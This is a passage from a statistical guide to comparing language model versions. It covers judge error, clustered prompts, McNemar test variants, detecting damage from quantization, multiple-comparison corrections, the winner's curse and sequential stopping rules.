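The 30 human ratings alone also gave a false finding 3.7% of the time, so the judge only added precision, as much as about 17 more human ratings per condition would. The gain can be even smaller when comparing versions. With 80 checked tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed Li's intervals by only 5%, about as much as checking nine more tasks would. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which tests a model's failure rate with an imperfect judge, finds that its method beats using the human labels alone only if the judge is accurate on both successes and failures. Once a developer has reason to suspect bias, the number of checked prompts largely determines what the comparison can detect.

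### How many ratings each prompt needs

Several ratings per prompt reduce random judge error, just as several answers reduce answer noise. If three raters each reverse 10% of verdicts independently, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Detecting a true win share of 60% then takes about 218 decided pairs and 654 ratings, compared with 304 of each for a single rater. The extra ratings save money only if another prompt with its two answers costs more than about four ratings. Asking the same model judge three times helps less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

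Research on ratings per item seems to recommend many more. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated people rating texts for qualities such as toxicity, and two models that had to match those ratings. Five to ten ratings per item were often too few. With 1,000 items, the comparison needed at least 25 raters per item when the score was the average distance from the human ratings. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to ratings in categories and found that a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough, with more than 10 per item.

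Those scores depend on how closely a model matches the whole spread of human opinion, which cannot be measured from a few ratings per item. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which one model was closer to the human ratings than the other, using more items with fewer ratings each worked better. A small shift in an item's average rating seldom changes which model is closer, even though it changes the distances.

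Later evidence is mixed even for counts of wins. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) based its simulations on real ratings. At the smallest number of total ratings that gave a significant result, counting wins worked best with 4 ratings per item on a set of social media comments, but with 100 on a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. The simulations replaced 30% of the worse model's responses at random, a far larger difference than most developers look for, so a few heavily rated items were enough to reveal it. One rating on each of many prompts is still the better starting point for ordinary preference judgments, but questions on which people genuinely disagree, such as what counts as offensive, justify more ratings per prompt.

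### Related prompts and the design effect

Test sets often contain groups of similar prompts, such as ten questions about one passage or ten rewordings of one request. If the new version handles one prompt in a group better, it will probably handle the others better too, so ten similar prompts carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

The *intra-cluster correlation* (ICC) measures this similarity. For a comparison of versions, it is the correlation between the results (1 for a win, 0 for a tie, −1 for a loss) of two prompts from the same group. The sum of m results with variance σ² and correlation ICC has variance

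$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,\text{ICC}\,\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}]$$

Related prompts multiply the number of prompts needed by the factor in square brackets, called the *design effect*. If the 1,000 prompts in the running example consisted of 100 groups of ten with an ICC of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The number of prompts needed would rise from 980 to about 1,860, and z would fall from 2.83 to 2.05.

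The ordinary sign test rejects too often when results are positively correlated. Cai (2021), in *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test*, proves this for normally distributed observations at any significance level below 25%, and shows that even one correlated pair is enough. Correlated results tend to have the same sign, so lopsided counts are more common than in fair coin flips, even when the versions are equally good. With a design effect of 1.9, the false-alarm rate is about 16% instead of 5%.

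A *clustered standard error* accounts for related prompts. The analyst subtracts the average difference from each prompt's difference, adds up the results within each group of related prompts, and squares each group's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of prompts. In Miller's calculations for the scores of Anthropic models, clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the ordinary ones on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has each question in ten languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

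Those ratios are for single scores. Pairing removes the effect of a passage that is hard for both versions, so the ICC of the differences is often smaller. It is large when the better version varies by topic.

Kotawala found both situations on MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as groups of about 859 questions each. For the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, the median ICC was only 0.001, but the groups are so large that this still gives a design effect of nearly 1.9. For the models in fourth and fifth place, whose accuracies differ by 6.6 points, the ICC was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5. That raised the number of questions needed to resolve the gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark's 12,032. Accounting for the grouping increased the number of unresolved gaps from four to six of the nine.

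The size of these corrections is uncertain because there are only 14 subjects. The overall finding was fairly stable when Kotawala resampled the subjects, with five or six gaps unresolved in 99.9% of the samples. But it depended on how the questions were grouped. Splitting each subject in half left five gaps unresolved, and grouping by difficulty left all nine. Random groups, which should have no effect, left the original four.

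The formula that gives 13,621 questions assumes that the extra ones come in new groups of the same size, so the test would need about 16 subjects. Adding 1,600 questions to the existing 14 subjects would hardly help. The unresolved gap is still statistically significant, with a corrected z of about 2.6, down from nearly 15.

Whether to treat subjects as groups depends on the conclusion the developer wants to draw. If customers will ask about the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the developer can treat the subjects as fixed, because they aren't a sample from a larger set. If the developer wants the conclusion to cover subjects outside the benchmark, performance on each subject is closer to a single observation, so the developer has a sample of only about 14.

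### Repeated judgments of one prompt are not new prompts

Copying every row of the running example's results five times would give 600 wins and 400 losses, and z would rise from 2.83 to 6.3 without any new information. Running each prompt five times and entering every verdict in the sign test is a milder form of the same error, because the five verdicts on a prompt form a group with a high ICC.

Zhou and colleagues found a median ICC of 0.744 for single scores, so five runs per problem give a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4. Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent would therefore give a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems. Averaging the runs on each problem and analysing those averages avoids the error.

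Raters who judge many prompts also create groups, since a lenient rater is lenient on all of them. In the social media data, the same people rated comments in batches of 20. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues accounted for the batches, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 for several scores, including the count of wins. A developer should therefore record who rated what, and spread each rater's work over different kinds of prompts.

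The increases from judge error and related prompts multiply. If 10% of verdicts are reversed and the design effect, measured on that judge's verdicts, is 1.9, the running example would need 980 × 1.56 × 1.9, or about 2,900 prompts. Replacing the groups of ten similar prompts with unrelated ones would cut this to about 1,530, a larger reduction than a perfect judge would give.

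## Running the test on one benchmark or several

In the running example, the chi-square form of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.005 and the exact form gives 0.006, so the developer can use either. With only a few decided pairs, the choice between them can determine whether a result is statistically significant. A developer who runs six benchmarks, or compares ten candidates with the old version, has to combine or correct the results, because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

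### Five versions of McNemar's test

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake use a small medical example in *How to calculate the McNemar mid-p test*. Doctors checked 21 children for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed the condition, one lost it and 13 did not change. That makes eight decided pairs, split 7 to 1, and 13 ties.

The *chi-square* version squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which gives (7 − 1)²/8 = 4.5 and p = 0.034.

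The *continuity-corrected* version subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it, because counts are whole numbers while the chi-square distribution is continuous. The statistic falls to (6 − 1)²/8 = 3.125, and p rises to 0.077.

The *exact conditional* version is the sign test. Eight fair coin tosses have 256 equally likely outcomes. One has no heads and eight have exactly one, so the probability of one head or fewer is 9/256. Doubling it to cover both directions gives p = 0.070. The test is called "conditional" because it takes the number of decided pairs as given.

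The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the result that actually occurred:

$$2 \times \left(\frac{9}{256} - \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{8}{256}\right) = \frac{10}{256} = 0.039$$

The *exact unconditional* version, which Suissa and Shuster published in 1991, treats the number of decided pairs as random too. For each possible decided rate, it adds up the probabilities of all results on 21 pairs whose z is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is the largest of these totals, here 0.035. Calculating it requires specialised software, whereas a spreadsheet can calculate the other four.

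So the same 7-to-1 split is significant at the 5% level under three versions of the test and not under two. The versions also differ in the minimum number of decided pairs that can produce a significant result. If all n decided pairs go the same way, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (½)ⁿ, which is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. The exact test therefore needs at least six decided pairs. With six, seven or eight, all of them must go the same way, and with nine, one can go the other way. The continuity-corrected version also needs at least six, mid-p needs five and chi-square needs four.

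Kassis reports a comparison below this limit. On 20 questions about experts' published views, an agent with a prepared file on the expert was compared with an agent that could search the same sources by keyword. Four models graded the answers. Depending on the grader, three to five pairs were decided, all in favour of the file, and the exact p-values ranged from 0.25 to 0.063. With so few decided pairs, no split could have reached the 5% level in the exact test. The chi-square version would have given a significant result under three of the four graders, and mid-p under one. Kassis leaves the question open, which is sensible because the difference rests on at most five questions.

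### Which version to use

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the 2013 paper that introduced the airway example, compares the five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, each with 10 to 100 pairs. It also calculates how many pairs each version needs to detect a real difference. The last column below is for a difference of 25 percentage points.

| Version | Average false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate | Pairs needed for 80% power |
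|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 4.3% | 5.4% | 42 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50 |
| Exact conditional | 2.0% | 3.7% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | 43 |

The chi-square version exceeded the 5% limit in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p for any situation and chi-square for analysts who can accept small violations. They advise against using the exact conditional or continuity-corrected versions. Their later review of 24 methods, *Recommended tests and confidence intervals for paired binomial proportions* (2014), lists chi-square and mid-p among the best tests. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI models, notes that analysts often prefer mid-p for small to moderate samples.

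The advice against the exact test is too strong. With eight decided pairs, mid-p rejects the null hypothesis at 7 to 1, and a split at least that uneven happens 7% of the time by chance. With seven pairs, it rejects only a unanimous result, which happens 1.6% of the time by chance. Mid-p's false positive rate stays below 5% only on average, as the number of decided pairs varies across comparisons. The exact test keeps the rate below 5% for every number of decided pairs. A developer who has promised such a limit, for example in a release rule, has a reason to use the exact test even though it needs more prompts. Otherwise, mid-p is the better choice when decided pairs are few.

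The versions of the test perform more similarly with larger samples. Kotawala simulated comparisons on 500 prompts, with 1,500 trials for each of five settings, and included a paired bootstrap in place of the unconditional test. All five methods had false-alarm rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. When the true difference was set so that theory predicted 80% power, the median power was 79% for chi-square, mid-p and the bootstrap, and 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected versions. In the worst setting, the exact test's power was 10 points below the 80% target.

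In the running example, with 200 decided pairs, the versions of the test differ only at 114 wins, which is enough for the chi-square and mid-p versions but one too few for the exact test. Accepting 114 wins raises the power to detect a true win share of 60% from about 79% to 83%, and raises the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 5.6%.

Borderline results of this kind do occur. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 questions about how an everyday scene continues, Kotawala found 295 questions that only Gemma 7B got right and 249 that only Llama 3 8B got right. The p-value is 0.049 by chi-square or mid-p and 0.054 by the exact test. Naming the version of the test before the run prevents an analyst from picking whichever p-value supports the conclusion they want. The evidence is equally weak with either p-value, because Gemma's lead is 0.46 percentage points, which would take about 20,000 questions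 to detect with 80% power.

### Scores finer than right and wrong

If a judge awards marks out of ten, or the developer averages several answers per prompt, the sign test throws away the size of each difference. A *permutation test* keeps it. The analyst first calculates the difference between the two versions' scores on each prompt, and then the average of those differences. If the versions are equally good, either score on a prompt could as easily have come from the other version, so the sign of each difference is arbitrary. The computer flips the signs at random, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. If k of m random averages are at least as large as the real one, the one-sided p-value is

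$$p = \frac{k + 1}{m + 1}$$

The added ones keep the p-value from ever being zero, which a finite number of random flips could not justify.

With few observations, the analyst can check every combination of signs. Kassis did so for six tasks. On all six, judges identified an agent's assumed persona less often when the task came with supporting documents. Only two of the 64 sign combinations are that extreme, so p = 0.031, the same as for six decided pairs in the sign test.

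Kübler and colleagues show the value of finer scores using two compressed variants of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the variants on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored the answers by how closely their wording matched that of correct answers.

| Analysis | Larger drop (4.0 points) | Smaller drop (1.0 point) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test on the scores | p = 0.00001 | p = 0.0014 |
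| Wins and losses only | p = 0.023 | p = 0.0018 |
| Scores cut to right or wrong at 0.5 | p = 0.042 | p = 0.047 |

On results scored only as right or wrong, the permutation test gave nearly the same p-values as the exact test, so the permutation test can be used throughout.

The *paired bootstrap*, which Kotawala recommends for graded scores, draws a new set of prompts of the original size, at random with replacement, and calculates the average difference on that set. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form a confidence interval, and the test rejects the null hypothesis if the interval excludes zero. The interval also shows how large the difference might be. Both methods should flip or redraw each prompt with all its answers together, or the whole group if prompts are related.

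### Detecting damage from compression

Engineers often *quantize* a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it runs faster or on cheaper hardware. Kübler and colleagues studied when a drop in accuracy after such a change is real. They tested 13 compressed variants of four models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They left out the mathematics benchmark for the 70B model because a formatting problem had reduced even the original model's score to almost zero. They used the one-sided exact test.

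The first tests covered four changes to how Llama 3.1 8B was run that should make no difference: a plain rerun, a different serving program, one processor instead of eight, and different hardware. Each changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores. In the plain rerun, 163 questions went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right, nearly all of them in mathematics. The tests flagged none of the four changes, and no p-value was below 0.56.

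They then stored the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, and accuracy fell by 0.79 points. The counts below come from their results, with z and the one-sided p-value calculated for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Only original right | Only compressed right | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 250 | 234 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.56 |
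| IFEval (following instructions) | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0.56 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 448 | 347 | 3.6 | 0.0002 |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | 479 | 393 | 2.9 | 0.002 |
| MuSR (multi-step stories) | 16 | 20 | −0.7 | 0.80 |
| All six | 1,241 | 1,042 | 4.2 | 0.00002 |

A developer who looked at each benchmark separately would see a loss on two, hardly any change on three and a small gain on one. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to reach a single verdict.

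The *pooled* test, shown in the last row, adds up the columns and treats the six benchmarks as one. Its p-value is 0.000017.

The *largest-drop* test takes the highest z of the six benchmarks, here 3.6 for MATH, and estimates how often the highest z would be at least that large if nothing had changed. A computer simulates one coin toss for each decided pair in each benchmark, records the highest of the six z values, and repeats the process many times. This gives p = 0.0009.

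*Fisher's method* combines the six p-values by adding up their natural logarithms and multiplying the sum by −2, which gives about 35. If nothing had changed, this number would follow a chi-square distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, two for each benchmark, so p = 0.0004.

In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test had the most power when all of them declined slightly, and the largest-drop test had the most when only one declined. Fisher's method came between them in both cases. The pooled test also has the advantage that, unlike the other two, its result doesn't change if someone splits a benchmark into subtopics. But it gives every question equal weight, so MMLU-Pro supplies almost half the evidence, and gains on one benchmark can hide losses on another.

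The tests gave different results for one of the 8-bit variants of the 8B model. It lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. On GPQA, however, it went from right to wrong on 17 questions and from wrong to right on only 4, so the largest-drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.013. Whether this variant is worse depends on whether the developer cares about graduate-level science in particular or about the average question.

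Kübler and colleagues call a variant significantly worse if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%. Each test can give a false alarm, so the rule guarantees only that the overall false alarm rate is at most 15%, three times the nominal level. The actual rate is lower in their simulations, because the three tests use the same data and often give false alarms together. To guarantee 5%, the developer can either choose one test in advance or require a p-value below 1.67% from at least one of the three.

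That requirement matters for the 0.29 points that Llama 3.3 70B lost with 8-bit intermediate results. The p-values are 2.5% (pooled), 4.6% (largest drop) and 7.6% (Fisher), and none is below 1.67%. The loss counts as detected at the 5% level only if the developer chose the pooled or the largest-drop test in advance. This case does not fully support the paper's claim that developers can use the method to confidently attribute drops of 0.3% to real damage. The 0.79-point loss passes easily.

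Even so, the tests did better than the rules of thumb the researchers took from earlier work. A rule that ignores drops of up to 2 points would have missed the 0.79-point loss. A rule that flags any variant whose scores change on at least 5% of questions would have flagged another 8-bit variant, whose scores changed on 8.7% of questions but whose accuracy rose slightly.

A significant result does not identify the cause. The 4-bit variant of the 70B model lost 39 points, far more than compression usually causes. The loss was much smaller when the researchers ran the variant in a different serving program, which suggested that the first program had a bug.

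### Testing many candidates

Suppose a developer trains ten candidates and tests each against the old version at the 5% level. If all ten are exactly as good as the old version, the probability of at least one false alarm can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. There are three common corrections.

Bonferroni's correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests and a 5% level, each test needs a p-value below 0.5%, which keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%.

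*Holm's* correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and rejects at least as often, so there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni's for the final analysis. As *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes it, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 5% divided by the number of tests, the next below 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on until one fails.

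The third correction controls the *false discovery rate*, which *Incoherent Values?* (2026) defines as the expected proportion of false positives among the differences declared. In the usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the analyst again sorts the p-values and finds the last one below 5% × its rank ÷ the number of tests. That result and all those before it count as significant.

The 13 compressed variants show how the corrections differ. Six of the pooled p-values are below 0.00002 and pass under any of the corrections. The seventh smallest is 0.025, for the 70B model's loss of 0.29 points. It fails Holm's rule, which requires it to be below 0.05/7, or 0.007, but passes Benjamini and Hochberg's, which has a limit of 0.05 × 7/13, or 0.027. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which runs one test on each of six medical language models, has a similar case. Its p-value of 0.011 becomes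 0.055 after Holm's correction and 0.033 after Benjamini and Hochberg's.

The looser standard suits a first screening, where the only consequence of a false discovery is a second test. A developer who will ship based on the result should use Holm's.

The correction has to cover every comparison the developer made and could have acted on, including unreported ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, illustrates this with nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ranking them involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models are not significant. All three have the same adjusted p-value, 0.065, because the procedure sorts results from the smallest raw p-value to the largest and raises any adjusted value that would be smaller than the one before it. A developer comparing ten candidates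 with one old version has only ten comparisons to correct for, unless they also want to rank the candidates.

Corrections raise the number of prompts needed, though by less than one might expect. The figures below use Bonferroni's rule, 80% power and the running example's target of 4 points at a decided rate of 20%.

| Comparisons | Significance level for each | Prompts needed | Fewest decided pairs for a significant exact test |
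|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 980 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.67% | 1,310 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1,660 | 9 |
| 40 | 0.125% | 2,070 | 11 |

The last row matches Kotawala's calculation for 40 comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the correction multiplied the required number of questions by 2.11. With the correction, 14 gaps were too small for the benchmarks to resolve, up from 11 without it.

On small test sets, the corrected tests are stricter than they need to be. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports that, in simulations with right-or-wrong scores, Holm's procedure produced a false alarm in only 0.2% of runs with 15 items, 1% with 30 and 2.6% with 100, when 5% was allowed. Hochberg's related procedure was hardly any better at finding the best candidate. With so few items, finer scores help more than a different correction. Averaged over all sample sizes, the chance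 of detecting the best candidate was 22% with right-or-wrong scores and about 40% with continuous ones.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Corrections limit false alarms, but they leave the winner's measured lead exaggerated. In the running example, the measured net difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If all ten candidates were exactly as good as the old version, the best of them would still lead it by about 1.5 points on average through luck.

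*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for systems that generate several modified versions of themselves and keep the one that scores best. On prompts that played no part in earlier choices, the winner's gain is overstated on average by

$$(1 - h^2) \times \sigma \times \kappa$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, and h² is the share of the variance in those gains that reflects real differences. κ is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate, about 1.54 for ten candidates. If the measured gains have a standard deviation of 2 points and half their variance is real, the winner's measured gain overstates its real gain by 0.5 × 2 × 1.54, or about 1.5 points.

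A single candidate can produce the same effect if the developer keeps it only when it scores higher. In the paper's example, a change makes the system worse by e, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. When the change scores higher anyway, the measurement overstates its effect by 1.53e on average, so the harmful change appears to improve the system by about 0.5e.

Requiring statistical significance makes the exaggeration worse when power is low. In the significant results of a 1,000-prompt comparison, a true improvement of 2 points looks like nearly 4, as calculated earlier, while one of 4 points looks like only 4.5. A barely significant win from a small comparison therefore needs the most discounting.

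Picking the top model on a leaderboard is the same kind of selection. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) counts 13 new top scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, each of which could be partly due to luck. In one example, it uses resampling to estimate that the leading score is 0.9 points too high and adjusts it to 78.3%. It also reports how often each model takes each rank in the resampled data, which shows whether first place is secure or shared among several models.

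The exaggeration does not always matter. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, points out that the loss from a wrong choice depends on which option the experimenter picks, not on that option's estimated value. If switching costs nothing, a developer can take the candidate with the best result. The size of the gain matters when the developer has to weigh it against higher running costs or wants to announce it.

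The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of prompts and compare it with the old version on another. The second comparison is a single test, so it needs no correction for the other candidates, and its estimate is free of the selection effect. The second set has to be large enough on its own, about 980 prompts in the running example. If the old version was itself chosen using the first set, fresh prompts also remove the luck in its score, which would otherwise make a better successor look worse than it is.

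### What to publish

Kotawala provides a checklist for reporting paired comparisons. The version below adds the items that the earlier calculations depend on and is filled in for the running example, assuming the developer tested one candidate on unrelated prompts.

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Wins, losses, ties and total | 120, 80, 800; 1,000 prompts |
| Net difference with 95% interval | 4 points (1.2 to 6.8) |
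| Test, direction and significance level, fixed beforehand | exact sign test, two-sided, 5% |
| p-value | 0.006 |
| Smallest difference worth detecting, and power | 4 points, about 80% |
| Answers per prompt, and who or what judged them | one from each version; answer key |
| Groups of related prompts | none |
| Candidates compared, and correction | one; none needed |
| Whether the same prompts served to pick the winner | no |
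| Results for each prompt | published as a file |

Kotawala's list also includes the ratio of the benchmark's size to the size needed to detect the observed gap. A developer making a single comparison can leave this ratio out because the p-value already determines it.

The first row matters most because a reader can use its three counts to recalculate the net difference, its interval and all five versions of the test. The accuracies alone, 62% and 58%, would not be enough. With the per-prompt file, readers can also regroup related prompts or compare either version with a third that answered the same questions.

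## Designs that allow a comparison to stop early

The tests described so far take place once, after the last of the 1,000 prompts. But a developer usually sees the verdicts as they come in. If the new version leads by 40 after 500 prompts, or is well behind, paying for another 500 seems wasteful. Repeating the ordinary test until it gives a significant result raises the false-alarm rate above 5%. A *sequential design* allows early stopping while keeping that rate at 5%.

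### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose two versions are equally good, and the developer calculates a p-value after every 200 of the 1,000 prompts, stopping as soon as it falls below 5%. At any of these five looks, a count that is lopsided by chance could cause a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the probability of at least one false alarm for equally spaced looks.

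| Looks at the 5% level | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five tests on separate data would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The rate here is lower because successive looks share much of their data, but it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

The calculation goes back to a 1969 paper by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, which Skovlund cites for the 14% in *Analyser underveis i randomiserte studier*, a Norwegian guide to interim analyses. Pocock's table assumes normally distributed measurements, but decided pairs behave like coin tosses. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives lower rates for coin tosses when the analyst tests after every toss: 5.5% by the 10th, 17% by the 50th and 23% by the 100th. The rate starts low because the first few tosses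 cannot give a significant result. It keeps rising, and reaches 26% by the 150th toss in *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014), a Statistics in Seattle blog post that reproduces the 1969 results by simulation.

Checking a leaderboard repeatedly also raises the risk of false conclusions. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and looked at the ranking 200 times. Methods designed for a single look, with a nominal error rate of 5%, produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

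A look at the results counts even if the developer continues the comparison afterwards, because a significant result would have ended it. It also counts if nobody recorded it.

### Group-sequential designs

One remedy is to plan a few looks at the data and require a smaller p-value at each. Before running the first prompt, the developer fixes the number of looks, their timing, and the p-value limit for each. At each look, the developer runs the ordinary test on all the data so far and stops if the p-value is below the limit.

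Pocock's method uses the same limit at every look, and that limit is 2.94% for two looks in total, 1.82% for four, 1.58% for five and 1.06% for ten. O'Brien and Fleming's limits start extremely strict and end near 5%. Here are both sets of limits for four looks in the running example, using Pocock's figures and those in Skovlund's guide. Beside each limit is the lead (wins minus losses) it requires if a fifth of prompts give a decided pair.

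| Prompts | Decided pairs | Pocock: p below | Lead needed | O'Brien–Fleming: p below | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 0.0182 | 17 | 0.00004 | 29 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.0182 | 24 | 0.0039 | 29 |
| 750 | 150 | 0.0182 | 29 | 0.0184 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.0182 | 34 | 0.0411 | 29 |

The last column follows from the definition. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that Pocock's design holds the standardised difference (z) constant across looks, while O'Brien and Fleming's holds the unstandardised total constant. For decided pairs that total is the lead, so O'Brien and Fleming's design stops at any planned look where one version is ahead by at least 29. A single test at the end would need a lead of 28. If the lead in the running example had grown by 10 every 250 prompts, it would have reached 30 at the third look, and both designs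 would have stopped there.

Pocock's limits make early stops much more likely. With a true win share of 60%, about one comparison in six stops at the first look and four in ten by the second. Under O'Brien and Fleming's limits, fewer than 1% stop at the first look and just under a fifth by the second. But Pocock's limits leave less of the 5% for the final look. With a maximum of 980 prompts, they lower the power from 80% to about 72%, and restoring it requires raising the maximum to about 1,180. O'Brien and Fleming's limits lower the power by about one point, which some 20 extra prompts would restore. Simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* also showed a small increase with one interim look, from a maximum of 500 per group to between 502 and 519. Skovlund thinks this small increase is probably why O'Brien and Fleming's method is so common in medical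 trials.

In Pocock's own example, a trial compared two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned looks and a p-value limit of 1.58% at each. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 4%, which would have been significant in a single test but did not meet the stricter limit. Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

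Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, apply Pocock's limits to models that answer questions about images, adding 100 examples at a time. They assume independent observations, a roughly normal test statistic and a number of looks fixed in advance. They also note that a user may stop for any reason without losing the guarantee. This holds if the user declares a difference only when the p-value is below the limit, since abandoning a comparison cannot cause a false alarm. They do not correct for the number of pairs when they compare many models.

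### Stopping because success has become unlikely

Developers may also want to stop when the new version has little chance of passing, which statisticians call stopping for *futility*. They can decide by calculating, at a planned look, the probability that the new version would still pass if it really had the hoped-for advantage.

Suppose the running example uses O'Brien and Fleming's limits, and after 500 prompts the new version has 50 wins and 50 losses. It then needs a lead of 30 from the next 100 decided pairs, which means 65 wins. (A lead of 29 is impossible because the lead over an even number of pairs is always even.) With a true win share of 60%, it would get those 65 wins only 18% of the time. The developer could reasonably adopt the rule "stop at 500 prompts unless the new version is ahead".

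This rule ends 54% of comparisons between equally good versions at the halfway point. A version with a true win share of 60% is not ahead at that point in less than 3% of runs, and most of those runs would have failed anyway, so power falls by less than half a percentage point. The rule stops a version with a true win share of 55% in about 18% of runs, but the full comparison would usually have missed it too.

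More aggressive futility rules are more harmful. In the A/B testing simulations, a naive rule brought power far below its 80% target. Skovlund adds that futility stops are often unplanned. Stopping this way does not raise the false-alarm rate, but the developer may abandon a version that would have passed.

### Wald's test on decided pairs

A group-sequential design allows a few looks at the data as they accumulate. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from 1945, allows a look after every verdict. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, manufacturers used the test for quality control during the Second World War.

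The developer starts by naming two win shares to choose between, here 50% (no difference) and 60% (the difference worth detecting). A win is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under the second as under the first, and a loss is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. Multiplying these ratios together for all the verdicts so far shows how much better 60% explains the data than 50% does. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a running total:

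- a win adds ln 1.2 = 0.182
- a loss subtracts 0.223
- a tie adds nothing

To accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a true win share of 60%, the developer stops when the total reaches either of two limits:

$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.05} = 2.77 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \ln\frac{0.20}{0.95} = -1.56$$

At 2.77 the developer declares the new version better, and at −1.56 gives up on it.

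Every sequence of verdicts that ends at the upper limit is at least 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as probable under a 60% win share as under 50%. If these sequences have a combined probability of 80% under a 60% win share, their combined probability under 50%, which is the false-alarm rate, is at most 80%/16 = 5%. The same reasoning about missed differences gives the lower limit.

Reaching the lower limit shows only that the data fit a 50% win rate better than a 60% one, not that the new version is worse. Testing for a decline requires a second running total with wins and losses swapped, and the developer may want that test to stop sooner when it measures harmful behaviour.

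### How long Wald's test takes

The average length follows from a simple identity: the average final total equals the average number of decided pairs times the average step. With a true win share of 60%, the average step is

$$0.6 \times 0.1823 - 0.4 \times 0.2231 = 0.0201$$

The total ends at 2.77 in 80% of runs and at −1.56 in the other 20%, so it averages 1.91. Dividing 1.91 by the average step of 0.0201 gives about 95 decided pairs. If the versions are equally good, the average step is −0.0204 and the average final total is −1.34, so the same division gives about 66 decided pairs.

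Near 55% the average step is zero, so the identity can't give the average number of steps. That number can instead be found by dividing the average squared final total by the average squared step. For a walk with no drift, the average squared final total is the product of the distances to the two limits, 2.77 × 1.56 = 4.32. The average squared step is 0.0407, which gives an average of about 106 steps.

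| True win share | Average decided pairs | Prompts, at a decided rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26 | 130 |
| 50% | 66 | 330 |
| 55% | 106 | 530 |
| 60% | 95 | 475 |
| 70% | 45 | 225 |
| *Fixed one-sided test, same error rates* | *153* | *765* |

These figures assume that the total lands exactly on a limit. The total actually overshoots slightly, so the true averages are a few pairs higher and the error rates are usually a little below their targets.

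The test ends soonest when the new version is clearly worse or much better than hoped. It takes longest when the true share lies between the two named shares, because neither fits the data well. If the true share is 55%, the test finds the new version better in only about 36% of runs, so a developer who would be satisfied with 55% should design the test around that figure and accept a longer comparison.

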